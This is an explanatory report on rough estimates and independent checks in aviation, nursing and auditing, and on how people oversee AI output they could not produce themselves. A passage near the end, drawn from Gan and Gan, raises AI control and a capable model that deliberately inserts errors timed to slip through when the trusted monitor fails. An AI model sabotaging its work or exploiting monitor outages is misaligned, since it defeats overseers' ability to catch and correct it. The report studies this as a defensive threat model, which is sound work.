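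The FAA adopted the proposal, much of it word for word, in its *Flightpath Management* (2022). *Flightpath Management* advises airlines to decide when pilots should make reasonableness checks and to teach them rules of thumb and ballpark figures. The FAA lists the guidance as active, but airlines don't have to follow it. The guidance draws on accidents and incidents in which crews managed their flight path badly. Neither the proposal nor the guidance reports a trial in which trained crews caught more errors than untrained ones.

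The same committee also proposed giving pilots practice at the calculations themselves. Some airlines expect crews to work out the aircraft's weight and balance by hand if the automatic system fails. In the FAA's *Training Information Automation Systems in the Operational Context* (2019), the committee recommends that these airlines train pilots in the manual method and keep them proficient, partly to offset the loss of skill. The recommendation sets no minimum amount of practice, unlike the rules on how recently a pilot must have landed an aircraft. A pilot who does this calculation a few times a year would at least work out totals near 343 tonnes, and might be more surprised to see 243 tonnes.

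### Teaching nurses to calculate doses

Nurse educators also want students to estimate. In *Nurse Education and Mathematical Competency*, a former dean says a nurse may use her phone to find 25% of 37, but should know the answer will be a bit less than 10, because 37 is close to 40. According to *Where do nursing students make mistakes when calculating drug doses?*, students can usually do simple sums but struggle when a calculation has several steps.

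Trials of dose-calculation teaching offer little evidence on whether estimating first would help. The review *Medication dosage calculation among nursing students* covers three studies of calculators. Grugnetti and colleagues randomly assigned second-year students to work with or without a calculator. Students with calculators did slightly better overall, but the difference could easily be chance. They did no better on problems that required them to understand what to calculate. Shockley and colleagues found that students with calculators made fewer arithmetic errors but more conceptual ones. Tarnow and West found no significant difference.

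A student who divides when she should multiply will get a wrong answer even with a calculator. Suppose a patient needs 250 milligrams of a drug that comes as 125 milligrams in 5 millilitres. The correct volume is 10 millilitres. A student who inverts the fraction gets 2.5 millilitres, which she could reject by noticing that 5 millilitres contain only half the dose. Estimating could therefore reveal some conceptual errors too, but only if she understands the problem well enough to tell whether the answer should be larger or smaller than the given volume.

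The review also describes a study by Wright in which one group of nursing students had a workshop, calculation books, and online and in-person tutorials, while another had only lectures. The first group retained their calculation skills significantly better, which is one of the few signs of a lasting benefit from these kinds of training. But the students received several kinds of help together, so it is unclear which one worked, and Wright measured their ability to calculate doses rather than to notice absurd ones.

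*Relationship between High School Mathematics Grade and Number of Attempts* cites a review by Stolic that found very few well-designed studies with enough participants. More recently, *Associations Between Numeracy, Mathematics Anxiety, Perceived Teaching Quality and Medication Calculation Competence*, by Al‐Ghraiybah, Zahr and colleagues, found that students with better basic numeracy, and those who rated their mathematics teaching more highly, were better at calculating doses. The researchers measured everything at one time, so good teaching may have improved the students' skills, or students who found the work easy may have rated their teachers more highly.

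None of these studies isolates the effect of estimating first. A trial could isolate it by teaching two groups the same method and asking only one to write down a rough dose before each calculation. Researchers would then plant a few absurd orders among ordinary ones, preferably months later, and see which students questioned them.

### Asking a second nurse

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check high-risk drugs. In an independent double check, each nurse works out the dose from the order without hearing the other's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse says something like "that's 4 millilitres, isn't it?" and the second confirms it.

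In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018), Douglass, Elder and Watson tested 43 pairs of nurses in a simulation. Of the 21 pairs told to double-check, 7 noticed a planted dosing error, compared with 2 of the 22 pairs in the single-check group. The second check seems to have helped, but two-thirds of the pairs who used it still missed the error.

A larger simulation in 2026 tested 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Nurses found 66% of planted errors when one checked alone and 78% when two checked independently. If each nurse had a 66% chance of finding an error, regardless of whether the other found it, at least one of the two would find it about 89% of the time. Pairs may have fallen short of this because some errors are hard for everyone to find. People may also check less carefully when they know a colleague will check too, and the researchers found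 signs of this, especially among nurses with less than five years of experience. Double-checking gave those nurses no clear benefit, while the experienced ones improved from 63% to 83%. Double-checking also took about five minutes longer for each set of drugs.

Nurses rarely check independently in ordinary work. Observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched nurses give 3,563 doses for which the rules required an independent double check. In 93% of cases the second nurse was primed, and in only 1% was the check independent. The error rate was about the same with or without a double check. When nurses chose to double-check doses that didn't require it, they made fewer errors, perhaps because they asked for help when they had doubts.

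*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses were less likely to follow the rules for double-checking when they were interrupted, had heavy workloads, worked in crowded medication rooms or had no colleague free to help. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems that record the second check made them more likely to follow the rules. But hospitals often count a check as done when a second nurse has signed for it, even though a signature doesn't show that she worked out the dose herself. A form on which the second nurse writes her own figure before seeing the first nurse's would provide better evidence.

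### Auditors' expectations

Auditing has a formal version of this practice. When auditors use a comparison of figures as evidence, International Standard on Auditing 520 requires them to estimate what the amount in the accounts should be. They must consider whether the estimate is precise enough to reveal an important error, and decide how large a difference they will accept without investigating.

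Suppose a company with 50 employees paid €2 million in wages last year. This year it raised pay by 3% and hired five more people halfway through the year at the average salary. An auditor expects the existing staff to cost €2.06 million and the new ones about €0.1 million, for a total of about €2.16 million. She decides to investigate any difference above €50,000. The accounts show €2.61 million, which is €450,000 more than she expected, so she asks why. Someone who knew only that wages should be a few million would see nothing wrong with that figure.

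Someone might have swapped two digits. If the auditor had seen €2.61 million first, she might have thought of overtime or bonuses and adjusted her expectation to fit. Kinney and Uecker (1982) and Biggs and Wild (1985) found in experiments that seeing a client's unaudited figures pulled auditors' judgments towards those figures. The standard requires the auditor to form an expectation, but she can see the accounts while she forms it.

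Audit firms could fairly easily have auditors estimate a figure before seeing it. One member of the team could give a colleague last year's wages, the pay rise and the number of new staff, and withhold this year's total until the colleague had written down an expectation. This would not help if the client had also supplied a false number of employees, so the auditor would still need some information from a source other than the client.

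### Estimating before seeing the result

In Jones's rough calculations, independent double checks and auditors' expectations, people have to commit to a figure before they see the one they are checking. There is good reason for this order, because research on anchoring shows that people's estimates tend to shift toward a number they have already seen.

Tversky and Kahneman (1974) showed people a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question. Northcraft and Neale (1987) found a similar effect in experts. They had estate agents visit and value the same house, but gave them different asking prices. Agents who saw a higher price generally valued the house more highly.

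Seeing the answer before estimating can greatly weaken a reasonableness check. In the model, someone whose estimates have a scatter of 0.05 would question a weight given as 243 tonnes instead of 343 about 84% of the time. If seeing 243 first moves her estimate 30% of the way towards it, measured in logarithms, that chance falls to about 55%. She could compensate by questioning smaller differences, but she probably wouldn't know how far her estimate had moved.

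If the error were tenfold, though, her estimate would still differ from the result by a factor of about five after a pull of 30%, and she would almost certainly notice. So for people who would make an estimate anyway, estimating first should matter most when the error is a factor of two or less. For everyone else, the main benefit is that the procedure makes them estimate at all.

People who estimate first may still not trust their estimate. Reys's participants made good estimates before they saw the calculator's answers, but usually accepted the answers anyway. Harvey and Fischer (1997) found that people who had made their own judgment typically moved only 20% to 30% of the way towards an adviser's. People seem to give up their own figure more readily for a calculator's than for another person's, perhaps because a calculator is almost always right.

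Auditors decide beforehand how large a difference they will accept, which partly guards against explaining it away later. An engineer sizing a 30-foot timber girder could do the same by writing "about 20 inches deep, and I'll look again if it's under 14 or over 28" before she runs the program. If the program gives 8 inches, she would have to break her own rule to explain the difference away.

There is good evidence that seeing a number first distorts people's estimates, but much weaker evidence that writing an estimate first leads professionals to catch more gross errors. The trials of independent double checks come closest to testing this, but they also add a second person, so they can't separate the benefit of the order from the benefit of the second person.

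### Keeping quantities in one format

Pilots and nurses can estimate first only if they know what values are normal, and the way equipment displays a quantity can make its normal values easier or harder to learn. The Paris crew saw the aircraft's weight under several names and in both kilograms and tonnes, and an American document might give it in pounds. A pilot who sees all three units has to convert them before comparing today's weight with yesterday's.

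An airline could instead show the take-off weight in whole tonnes, under one name, on every screen and document the crew uses. After a few dozen flights, pilots would probably remember that a full 777 freighter weighs about 340 tonnes. The first digit matters most, but the first officer at Melbourne usually looked at the right-hand ones. A wrong first digit is harder to overlook in 263 than in 262,900. Crews could still call up the exact figure when they needed it.

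Hospitals could apply the same idea to children's doses by always showing the dose per kilogram next to the total. The usual dose per kilogram varies much less with a child's size than the total does, so nurses would have a better chance of learning it. The child's weight would have to appear too, because a wrong weight can make an overdose look normal per kilogram.

Once a consistent format is in place, it takes no extra time, whereas a double check takes two nurses several minutes for every dose. But the format helps only people who look at the number and think about its size. It could also make a wrong entry look more official if every screen copies it in the same format. The idea is a sensible response to what went wrong at Paris, but it still needs a trial. Researchers could train two groups of pilots on the same flights, one with mixed formats and one with a single format, and then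 ask both to write down the normal weights from memory.

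## Checking AI output that the overseer could not have produced

The Paris pilots could have worked out the aircraft's weight correctly with a pencil and a few minutes. But people often ask AI for things they could not produce themselves, such as a program in a language they don't know or a calculation that only a few specialists understand. They may still recognise a gross error, because judging whether an answer is roughly the right size takes much less knowledge than working it out.

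### Where a rough estimate still works

Suppose an AI system plans a one-day conference for 200 people and budgets £60,000 for catering. The organiser may not know how the system reached that figure, but she knows that lunch and coffee cost about £30 a head. The budget is ten times the £6,000 or so she expects, so she asks for an explanation. Her estimate depends only on what she knows about conferences, so she could check a colleague's figure the same way.

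People who know the field can check doses, loads and forecasts in the same way. A librarian whose library had 100,000 visits last year can reject a forecast of 900,000 for next year without understanding the forecasting method.

An estimate helps less when the wrong answer is still a plausible size. In the detection model, even someone with precise reference values misses about half of all 25% errors, so a catering budget of £7,500 might well go unnoticed. An estimate also helps less when the output isn't a quantity, because a program can have a normal length and running time and still do the wrong thing.

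For a new result that nobody has a reference value for, a rough estimate may be impossible.

### Research problems in physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished calculations from current theoretical physics research. Without AI, a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring specialties considerably longer. The researchers doubted that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right at an average cost of less than $3 per problem.

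One problem is to calculate the Page time for an unusual arrangement in four dimensions. The Page time is roughly when a black hole starts to give back information. The answer is a single number, and 0.6, 6 and 60 would look equally reasonable to most people, even most physicists.

A published paper solves a similar problem in five dimensions. Two of the weaker systems, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used its formulas without adapting them to four dimensions. Chandra and colleagues say that an expert would have found this obvious, but presumably from noticing the formulas rather than the size of the result.

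The stronger systems' mistakes were subtler. In one problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used starting data from a related paper instead of the data given in the question. After a mistake like that, every later step could be correct, and the answer might still be about the right size.

Long chains of reasoning are also hard to check. In a set of linked problems about electrons in materials, GLM made an early sign error and carried it through the rest. If a calculation has 50 steps and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 50 are right is only about 60%. Someone who can't estimate the final answer has to check the steps, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that AI agents produce steps faster than people can review them. It describes experienced developers who instead rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its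 tests.

### False alarms when the AI is usually right

Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Each corrected solution matched Astra's answer.

They don't say how many of the human solutions were wrong. If four were, the markers began with five disagreements, and the human solution was at fault in all but one. If an expert and Astra had made the same mistake, the answer would have counted as correct.

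Human checkers will have this trouble more often as AI improves, even if they get no worse at checking. Suppose a checker catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers. The table shows the results for 10,000 answers.

| | 5% of answers are wrong | 0.5% of answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 500 | 50 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 450 | 45 |
| Correct answers flagged | 475 | about 498 |
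| Share of flags that are right | 49% | 8% |
| Errors missed | 50 | 5 |

When the AI makes a tenth as many errors, the share of the checker's objections that are right falls from about half to about one in 12. To get back to half, she would have to cut her false alarms from 5% of correct answers to about 0.5%.

The result then depends on what she does with the flagged answers. If she replaced them all with her own, she would make about 498 correct answers wrong and repair at most 45 errors. With the five errors she missed, that would leave at least 503 wrong answers, about ten times the 50 there would have been if nobody had checked.

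If she takes a second look instead, the flags are still useful, because a flagged answer is about 17 times as likely to be wrong as the average one. But if each second look takes an expert a day, as it might for a typical physics problem, finding 45 errors would take 543 days, or about 12 days per error. That could be worthwhile for a bridge, but probably not for a catering budget.

### Whether people catch wrong AI answers

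The 90% in this example may be far too high. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven trick questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

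Some participants could consult a chatbot as they worked. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half the questions, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

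Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because people without it got 54% of the questions wrong, presumably often with the same tempting answer. If those who consulted the chatbot were about as good at the questions as everyone else, it misled them in roughly 26% of cases, and they would have been wrong without it in another 54%.

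A rough estimate would not have helped much with questions like the bat-and-ball problem, because 5 and 10 cents are both believable prices in a puzzle. Putting the answer back into the question exposes the mistake in a few seconds, and most participants could surely have done that arithmetic.

In another of the experiments, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they got from the chatbot, compared with 20.0% for the others. Since the same people got both the pay and the feedback, we can't tell which helped, but the feedback seems likely to have mattered because it showed them that the chatbot was often wrong. Even so, the paid group got only 45.5% right on questions where the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a question they had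 to answer without it.

The rigged chatbot was wrong about half the time. People who were used to much more reliable systems had some reason to trust it, at least at first. At work they would see fewer errors but also get less feedback, which might come months later.

People with access to AI are also less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants could decline to answer. Participants with access to AI advice almost never declined, even though the advice was usually wrong, and offering money for accuracy didn't change this. This is worrying for oversight, because someone checking work beyond their own knowledge often ought to say that they can't tell.

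People have some ability to tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's top two answers to questions where its confidence was low. They adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong.

Experience seems to help people resist wrong AI suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online crowd workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion made more mistakes than people who didn't, and the suggestion misled crowd workers more easily than tutors. Adding the AI's written reasoning made people more likely to accept a wrong suggestion.

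Doctors and laypeople differed similarly in an experiment that Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, nearly 800 people used an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning. For laypeople, the explanations improved accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care doctors' accuracy changed little when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Xu suggests that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while people with less experience may treat it as part of the evidence.

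People who oversee AI work they could not have done themselves are closer to the laypeople. A doctor checking a physics calculation would have no more protection than anyone else.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Xu and colleagues also varied whether people saw the AI's suggestion before or after forming their own judgment. Those who saw it first deferred to it more, and even doctors did this. The result fits older research on anchoring and supports the advice to estimate first.

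*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 70 American doctors diagnosed written cases with help from a customised version of GPT-4. Some gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's analysis, and the others saw the analysis first. Doctors who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the analysis. Those who saw it first scored 85%. The difference between 82% and 85% could easily be due to chance, but the doctors who saw the analysis first did 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and the next steps.

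The two studies can both be right. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI scored 87% on its own, so doctors who deferred to it usually gained. The researchers didn't plant wrong advice, so the trial is weak evidence of how well doctors catch errors. Answering first protects people from the AI's mistakes, but it also makes them slower to accept its correct answers. Which effect is larger depends on how often the AI is right and how much harm each mistake does.

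People who don't know a subject also give up their first answer easily. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered questions and then saw the AI's prediction. When it differed from their own answer, they adopted it 81.8% of the time if they had been least confident and 35.9% if they had been most confident. Deferring when unsure is sensible, but it means a first guess gives someone outside their own field little protection against the AI's mistakes. The study was small, and the researchers looked for this pattern only after collecting the data.

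So answering first makes most sense when the overseer knows the field and can write down a rough figure in a minute, as the conference organiser could. Making a doctor diagnose every case first takes more time and may lose some of the AI's advantage.

### Whether using AI weakens learning

People who let AI do their work may not learn enough to check it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this by giving 52 software developers two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

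The developers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives the difference as 17%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill an overseer of AI-written programs most needs. Shen and Tamkin think this is because developers without AI made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. On average, the AI group was not significantly faster.

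How developers used the assistant seems to have affected their quiz scores. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, while four who had it write everything averaged 39%. The groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn.

The experiment lasted about an hour and tested people immediately, so it can't show what they would know after a year of working with AI. It is good evidence that people failed to form a skill over a short period, but not that they lost one, because nobody knew the library beforehand. Chandra and colleagues have a similar worry about physics. Until recently, some of their problems would have been suitable first projects for young researchers, but the team no longer thinks it appropriate to assign such problems for the sake of the result.

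In the first pilot study, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second about a quarter did so despite a stricter warning. An employer who tells staff to make an estimate before consulting AI should expect some of them to consult it first.

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, followed AI use at a German university institute over six months. They surveyed 21, 36 and 23 students and staff in three waves. The share who used AI every day rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. Across four mathematical problems, accuracy ranged from 95.2% on the easiest, a simple percentage, to 47.8% on the hardest, which asked for the best solution under several constraints. On the hardest problem, participants' belief that they were right exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points. The researchers concluded that producing solutions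 has become easier and that checking them is now the bottleneck.

That may be true, but the study is weak evidence for it. The participants were volunteers from one institute, some of whom left or joined between waves, and 47.8% is 11 of 23 people. With no comparison group that worked without AI, we can't tell whether AI affected accuracy, and people would do worse on harder problems anyway. The confidence figures are self-reported and come only from participants who had used ChatGPT, while the accuracy figures come from all submitted answers, so the gap between them may partly reflect who answered. Hümmer and colleagues describe the study as a pilot and say it can't establish causes.

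### Units, bounds and limiting cases

An overseer who can't estimate an answer can often test it in other ways. Suppose one pipe fills a tank in a hours and another fills it in b hours, and an AI system gives her a formula for how long they take together. She can check the units by seeing whether the formula gives an answer in hours. She can also check it against an upper bound, because the two pipes together must be faster than either alone. If they take 3 and 6 hours separately, the answer must be under 3.

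She can then try cases where the answer is obvious. Two equal pipes should take half as long as one. If the second pipe lets in almost no water, b becomes very large and the answer should approach a, the time for the first pipe alone. This second check uses a limiting case, in which a quantity becomes very large or very small.

| Formula | Answer for 3 and 6 hours | In hours? | Under 3 hours? | Half the time for equal pipes? | Close to a when b is enormous? |
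|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a × b | 18 | No | No | No | No |
| (a + b) ÷ 2 | 4.5 | Yes | No | No | No |
| (a + b) ÷ 4 | 2.25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| (a × b) ÷ (a + b) | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third formula gives 2.25 hours instead of 2. A rough estimate would almost certainly miss an error of 12.5%, but the limiting case reveals it, because there the formula gives an infinite filling time even though the first pipe could fill the tank alone.

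These checks work on new results because they test them against old ones. A new theory of gravity, for example, has to agree with Newton's for slow objects in weak gravity, and a physicist can test this without knowing what the theory should predict near a black hole.

Each check misses some errors. Checking units can't reveal a missing factor of 2 or a wrong sign. Bounds are often so wide that most wrong answers fall inside them. A formula can be right in both limiting cases and wrong in between. To check limiting cases, an overseer also needs the formula or results for several different inputs. Chandra and colleagues turned formulas into single numbers so that they could mark answers automatically, but someone who has only the number 2.25 can't check a limiting case.

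### Intermediate results and second models

An overseer can also ask for intermediate results she can judge. In one hour the first pipe fills a third of the tank and the second fills a sixth, so together they fill half the tank in an hour and all of it in two. For the conference, she could ask for the number of meals and the price of each. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who answered smaller parts of a question, without directly seeing the model's answers, did not show the same tendency to follow its mistakes.

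This doesn't reveal a missing step, such as the depreciation entries that AccComp's accountants didn't know they needed. As AI systems get better at arithmetic, checking it may also catch a smaller share of their errors. *PHYRD* (2026), another test of AI on theoretical physics, compared 209 pairs of answers that models gave with and without tools. With tools, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67, but conceptual errors went from 70 to 75.

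Asking a second model takes little effort and doesn't require the overseer to know the subject. If two models are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same question only 0.25% of the time. But models may make the same mistakes. When Chandra and colleagues cut off internet access, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek all answered the black hole problem by calculating lengths instead of the areas the problem required. Someone who compared their methods might have taken the agreement as confirmation.

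The second model also shouldn't see the first answer. In the trial with doctors, Everett and colleagues checked in 58 cases whether the AI's list of possible diagnoses included all three of the doctor's. It did in 3% of cases when the AI went first, but in 48% when it had already seen the doctor's answer. Agreement in the second situation is partly a repetition of the doctor's own answer, so it isn't an independent second opinion.

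### Machine-checked proof and the question itself

The strictest check is a formal proof, which people or AI systems write in a language that lets a computer test every step. A reader can rely on a proof thousands of lines long without following it. Such proofs are especially valuable now that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics. Chandra and colleagues mention the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, whose solution OpenAI released with a formal proof.

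The computer confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. A person still has to read the theorem and its definitions and decide whether they express what people wanted to know. For a result about the physical world, that person must also decide whether the assumptions are true.

A computer could prove that two pipes that take 3 and 6 hours to fill a tank on their own will fill it together in 2 hours if both run steadily and no water escapes. The answer would also pass the tests of units, bounds and limiting cases, and a second model would give the same answer. But if the tank has a leak that would empty it in 4 hours, the pipes add half a tank an hour while the leak removes a quarter, so the tank takes 4 hours to fill instead of 2.

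Chandra and colleagues describe a similar division of work in physics. Before physicists have a calculation to check, they must construct a theory, choose a question to ask of it and turn that question into something they can calculate. The researchers think people still have to guide AI through these stages.

Even careful experts can pose a question badly. After the final tests, an automated review found that two of the 50 physics problems did not fully specify their conventions, so the researchers had to allow more than one answer. They say the solution to the only problem Astra failed involves some play on the terms in the question. At this level of accuracy, an overseer may find more faults by rereading the question than by recalculating the answer. She can also ask the AI to list its assumptions in plain words. Someone who has seen the tank could then object to "no water escapes" even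 if they couldn't do the algebra.

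## How much human checking ability to keep when automated checks are good

A second AI model, a proof checker or a dose limit can do much of the checking that people used to do. But when software breaks down, or an organisation takes on work that its software can't check, people have to find the errors themselves. Their ability to do this is the organisation's checking capacity, and maintaining it takes time and money even in years when nobody needs it.

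In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) model how much human checking ability an organisation would choose to keep. They conclude that an organisation with a better automated checker will usually keep less, even if its managers foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of every missed error.

### Why a better checker makes extra skill worth less

In the model, staff get evidence about a result from their general knowledge, their trained skill and the automated checker. These amounts of evidence add up, and errors become easier to tell from correct results as the total grows. If staff question 5% of correct results, then

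share of errors found = Φ(√(general knowledge + skill + checker) − 1.645)

Here Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The 1.645 comes from the false-alarm rate of 5%, because that share of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the middle.

The evidence that a rough estimate gives against a wrong result is the square of the ratio between the error and the scatter of the person's estimates, both measured in base-10 logarithms. An engineer whose estimates have a scatter of 0.15 has about 1 unit of evidence against a weight of 243 tonnes that should be 343, and about 44 units against a tenfold error.

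Suppose general knowledge provides 0.25 units and the staff have 2 units of skill. The table shows how many of 1,000 errors they would find with that much skill and with one more unit.

| Automated checker | Found with 2 units of skill | Found with 3 units | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 442 | 563 | about 120 |
| Weak (2.25 units) | 683 | 758 | 75 |
| Strong (16 units) | 996 | 997 | 1 |

While the strong checker is working, the extra unit of skill finds only one more error in 1,000, so it is hard to justify paying for it. If the checker failed, the extra unit would find about 120 more. If each checker is down 20% of the time, the extra unit finds an average of 84 more errors in 1,000 with the weak checker, but only 25 with the strong one. An organisation that weighs costs against benefits will therefore buy less skill when it has the strong checker.

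### What happens when the checker fails

Gan and Gan compared three imaginary organisations that differ only in the quality of their automated checker. Each can maintain people's skill by training them or by leaving them some routine work as practice. Skill fades by 15% per period. Each organisation chooses the mix that minimises the combined cost of practice, training and missed errors. The table shows what happens when the checker breaks down after working for a long time.

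| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors found while it works | When it first fails | 1 period later | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker gives up all routine practice and keeps only a little training. When the checker fails, its staff find 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 12.6% that people with no special training would find. They improve quickly because the organisation starts rebuilding their skill at once. But the model measures time in periods that could be a week or a year long, so a manager can't use it to predict how long the weakness would last.

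The better checker is still worth having. Over a long history of working and failed periods, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. The organisation with the best checker does worse only during failures, when it misses 41.3% compared with 23.0%.

These averages assume that errors arrive at the same rate whether or not the checker works. A software update could disable the checker and introduce errors at the same time, or an attacker could wait for a failure. Gan and Gan apply this to AI control, in which a trusted model selects some of a more capable model's outputs for people to audit. If the capable model inserted errors deliberately, they would be most likely to get through just after the trusted model failed. To find 99% of them then, staff would need 15.5 units of skill, more than six times what the middle organisation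 keeps.

An organisation worried about such moments could require its staff always to be able to find, say, at least half of all errors without the checker. In the illustration, this adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because organisations using them already keep enough skill. With the best checker, it raises costs by about 15%, but they are still about a third lower than with the middle one. A firm could therefore buy the best checker and spend part of the saving on practice.

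Staff can also find more errors during a failure by questioning more results. If the organisation with the best checker accepts false alarms on 20% of correct results instead of 5%, its staff find 50.6% of errors at the start instead of 21.5%, with no extra skill. If 10 results in 1,000 are wrong, they would find about five errors instead of two, but raise about 198 false alarms instead of 50. Fifty extra investigations for each extra error found may be reasonable for a few days if an error could kill someone, but not for months of routine invoices.

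### How much skill to hold while new training takes effect

If managers wait until the checker has failed to retrain people, the organisation may be short of skill until the training takes effect. Suppose it needs 1 unit of skill, has exactly that much when the checker fails, and loses 10% of what it has each period. If new training has no effect until four periods after the failure, the organisation will fall short from the first period onwards, with 0.9 units after one period, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three.

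To have 1 unit left after three periods, it needs a starting stock S such that

S × 0.9³ = 1, so S = 1 ÷ 0.729 = 1.372

It therefore has to hold about 37% more skill than the task requires. This margin grows quickly with the delay. If training took eight periods to take effect, the starting stock of skill would have to be 1 ÷ 0.9⁷, or about 2.09, times what the task requires.

Training already under way reduces the margin. If trainees who started earlier add 0.1 units each period, they replace the 10% that fades, and a starting stock of 1 is enough. The margin is also smaller if people regain skill by checking results by hand during the failure, or if the checker comes back sooner.

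*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that human ability doesn't return by itself when organisations withdraw an AI system, though they often expect it to. The paper offers no measurements, but AccComp's accountants needed about two years of study and practice to recover their ability.

### When the result fails

All these figures are illustrative, because Gan and Gan chose the rate at which skill fades, the cost of practice and the frequency of failures rather than measuring them in a real organisation. Their checkers are out of action 20% of the time, far more than most firms would tolerate. If failures were rarer, an organisation that only minimised expected costs would have less reason to keep skill, and might do even worse when a failure happened.

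The result also depends on extra human skill being worth less when the checker is better. Some tools make extra skill worth more. A more detailed scan may help an experienced doctor more than a novice, so a hospital that buys it might want more experienced doctors.

Very strict limits on false alarms can have the same effect. Someone allowed to object only when the evidence is overwhelming will rarely do so with just a little, so skill and a weak checker may each be of little use alone but useful together. According to Gan and Gan, this can happen only when the false-alarm rate is below about 2.3%. Even then, their conclusion about investment holds if the checker and people's general knowledge together find at least half of the errors.

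The model assumes that people and software make mistakes independently when it combines their evidence. If staff use the same wrong weight as the program, as the Paris pilots did, their agreement adds no evidence. The model also leaves out automation bias, and it covers a failure only after someone has recognised it. An automated checker that stopped detecting errors but kept approving results could do harm for months before anyone turned to the human reserve.

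Gan and Gan rely partly on the Polish colonoscopy study as evidence that unaided performance declines, though they acknowledge that something other than lost skill may explain its result. If people keep a skill for years without practice, an organisation needs to spend little on preserving it. Gan and Gan propose introducing a checking tool to different teams in a random order, then testing each team without it at intervals. Such a trial could show whether the tool weakens people's skill and whether extra training prevents the loss.

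### Rules that require recent practice

Some regulators set a minimum amount of practice. *Subpart F—Licenses*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires operators at American nuclear power plants to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every quarter to stay active. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under a qualified colleague's direction, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to the role.

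Operators also take an operating test every year and practise abnormal events, on a simulator if necessary. They practise for a loss of coolant or electrical power every year, and for a failed automatic control system or nuclear instrument every two years. The coolant exercises include working out how fast coolant is leaking, which is closer to estimation than the other exercises are.

The rules may change, because in September 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed an overhaul of its reactor regulations. The changes include more flexibility in licensing control-room staff (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*), though this need not mean less practice. The overhaul also affects the part of the regulations that contains the shift minimum (NRC, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*). The final version is expected on 31 March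 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*).

American airline pilots have a lighter requirement. Under eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, they must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft, or in an approved simulator, within the preceding 90 days. According to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, pilots who miss this minimum must requalify under an examining pilot, which includes handling an engine failure during take-off and flying an instrument approach to the lowest permitted limits.

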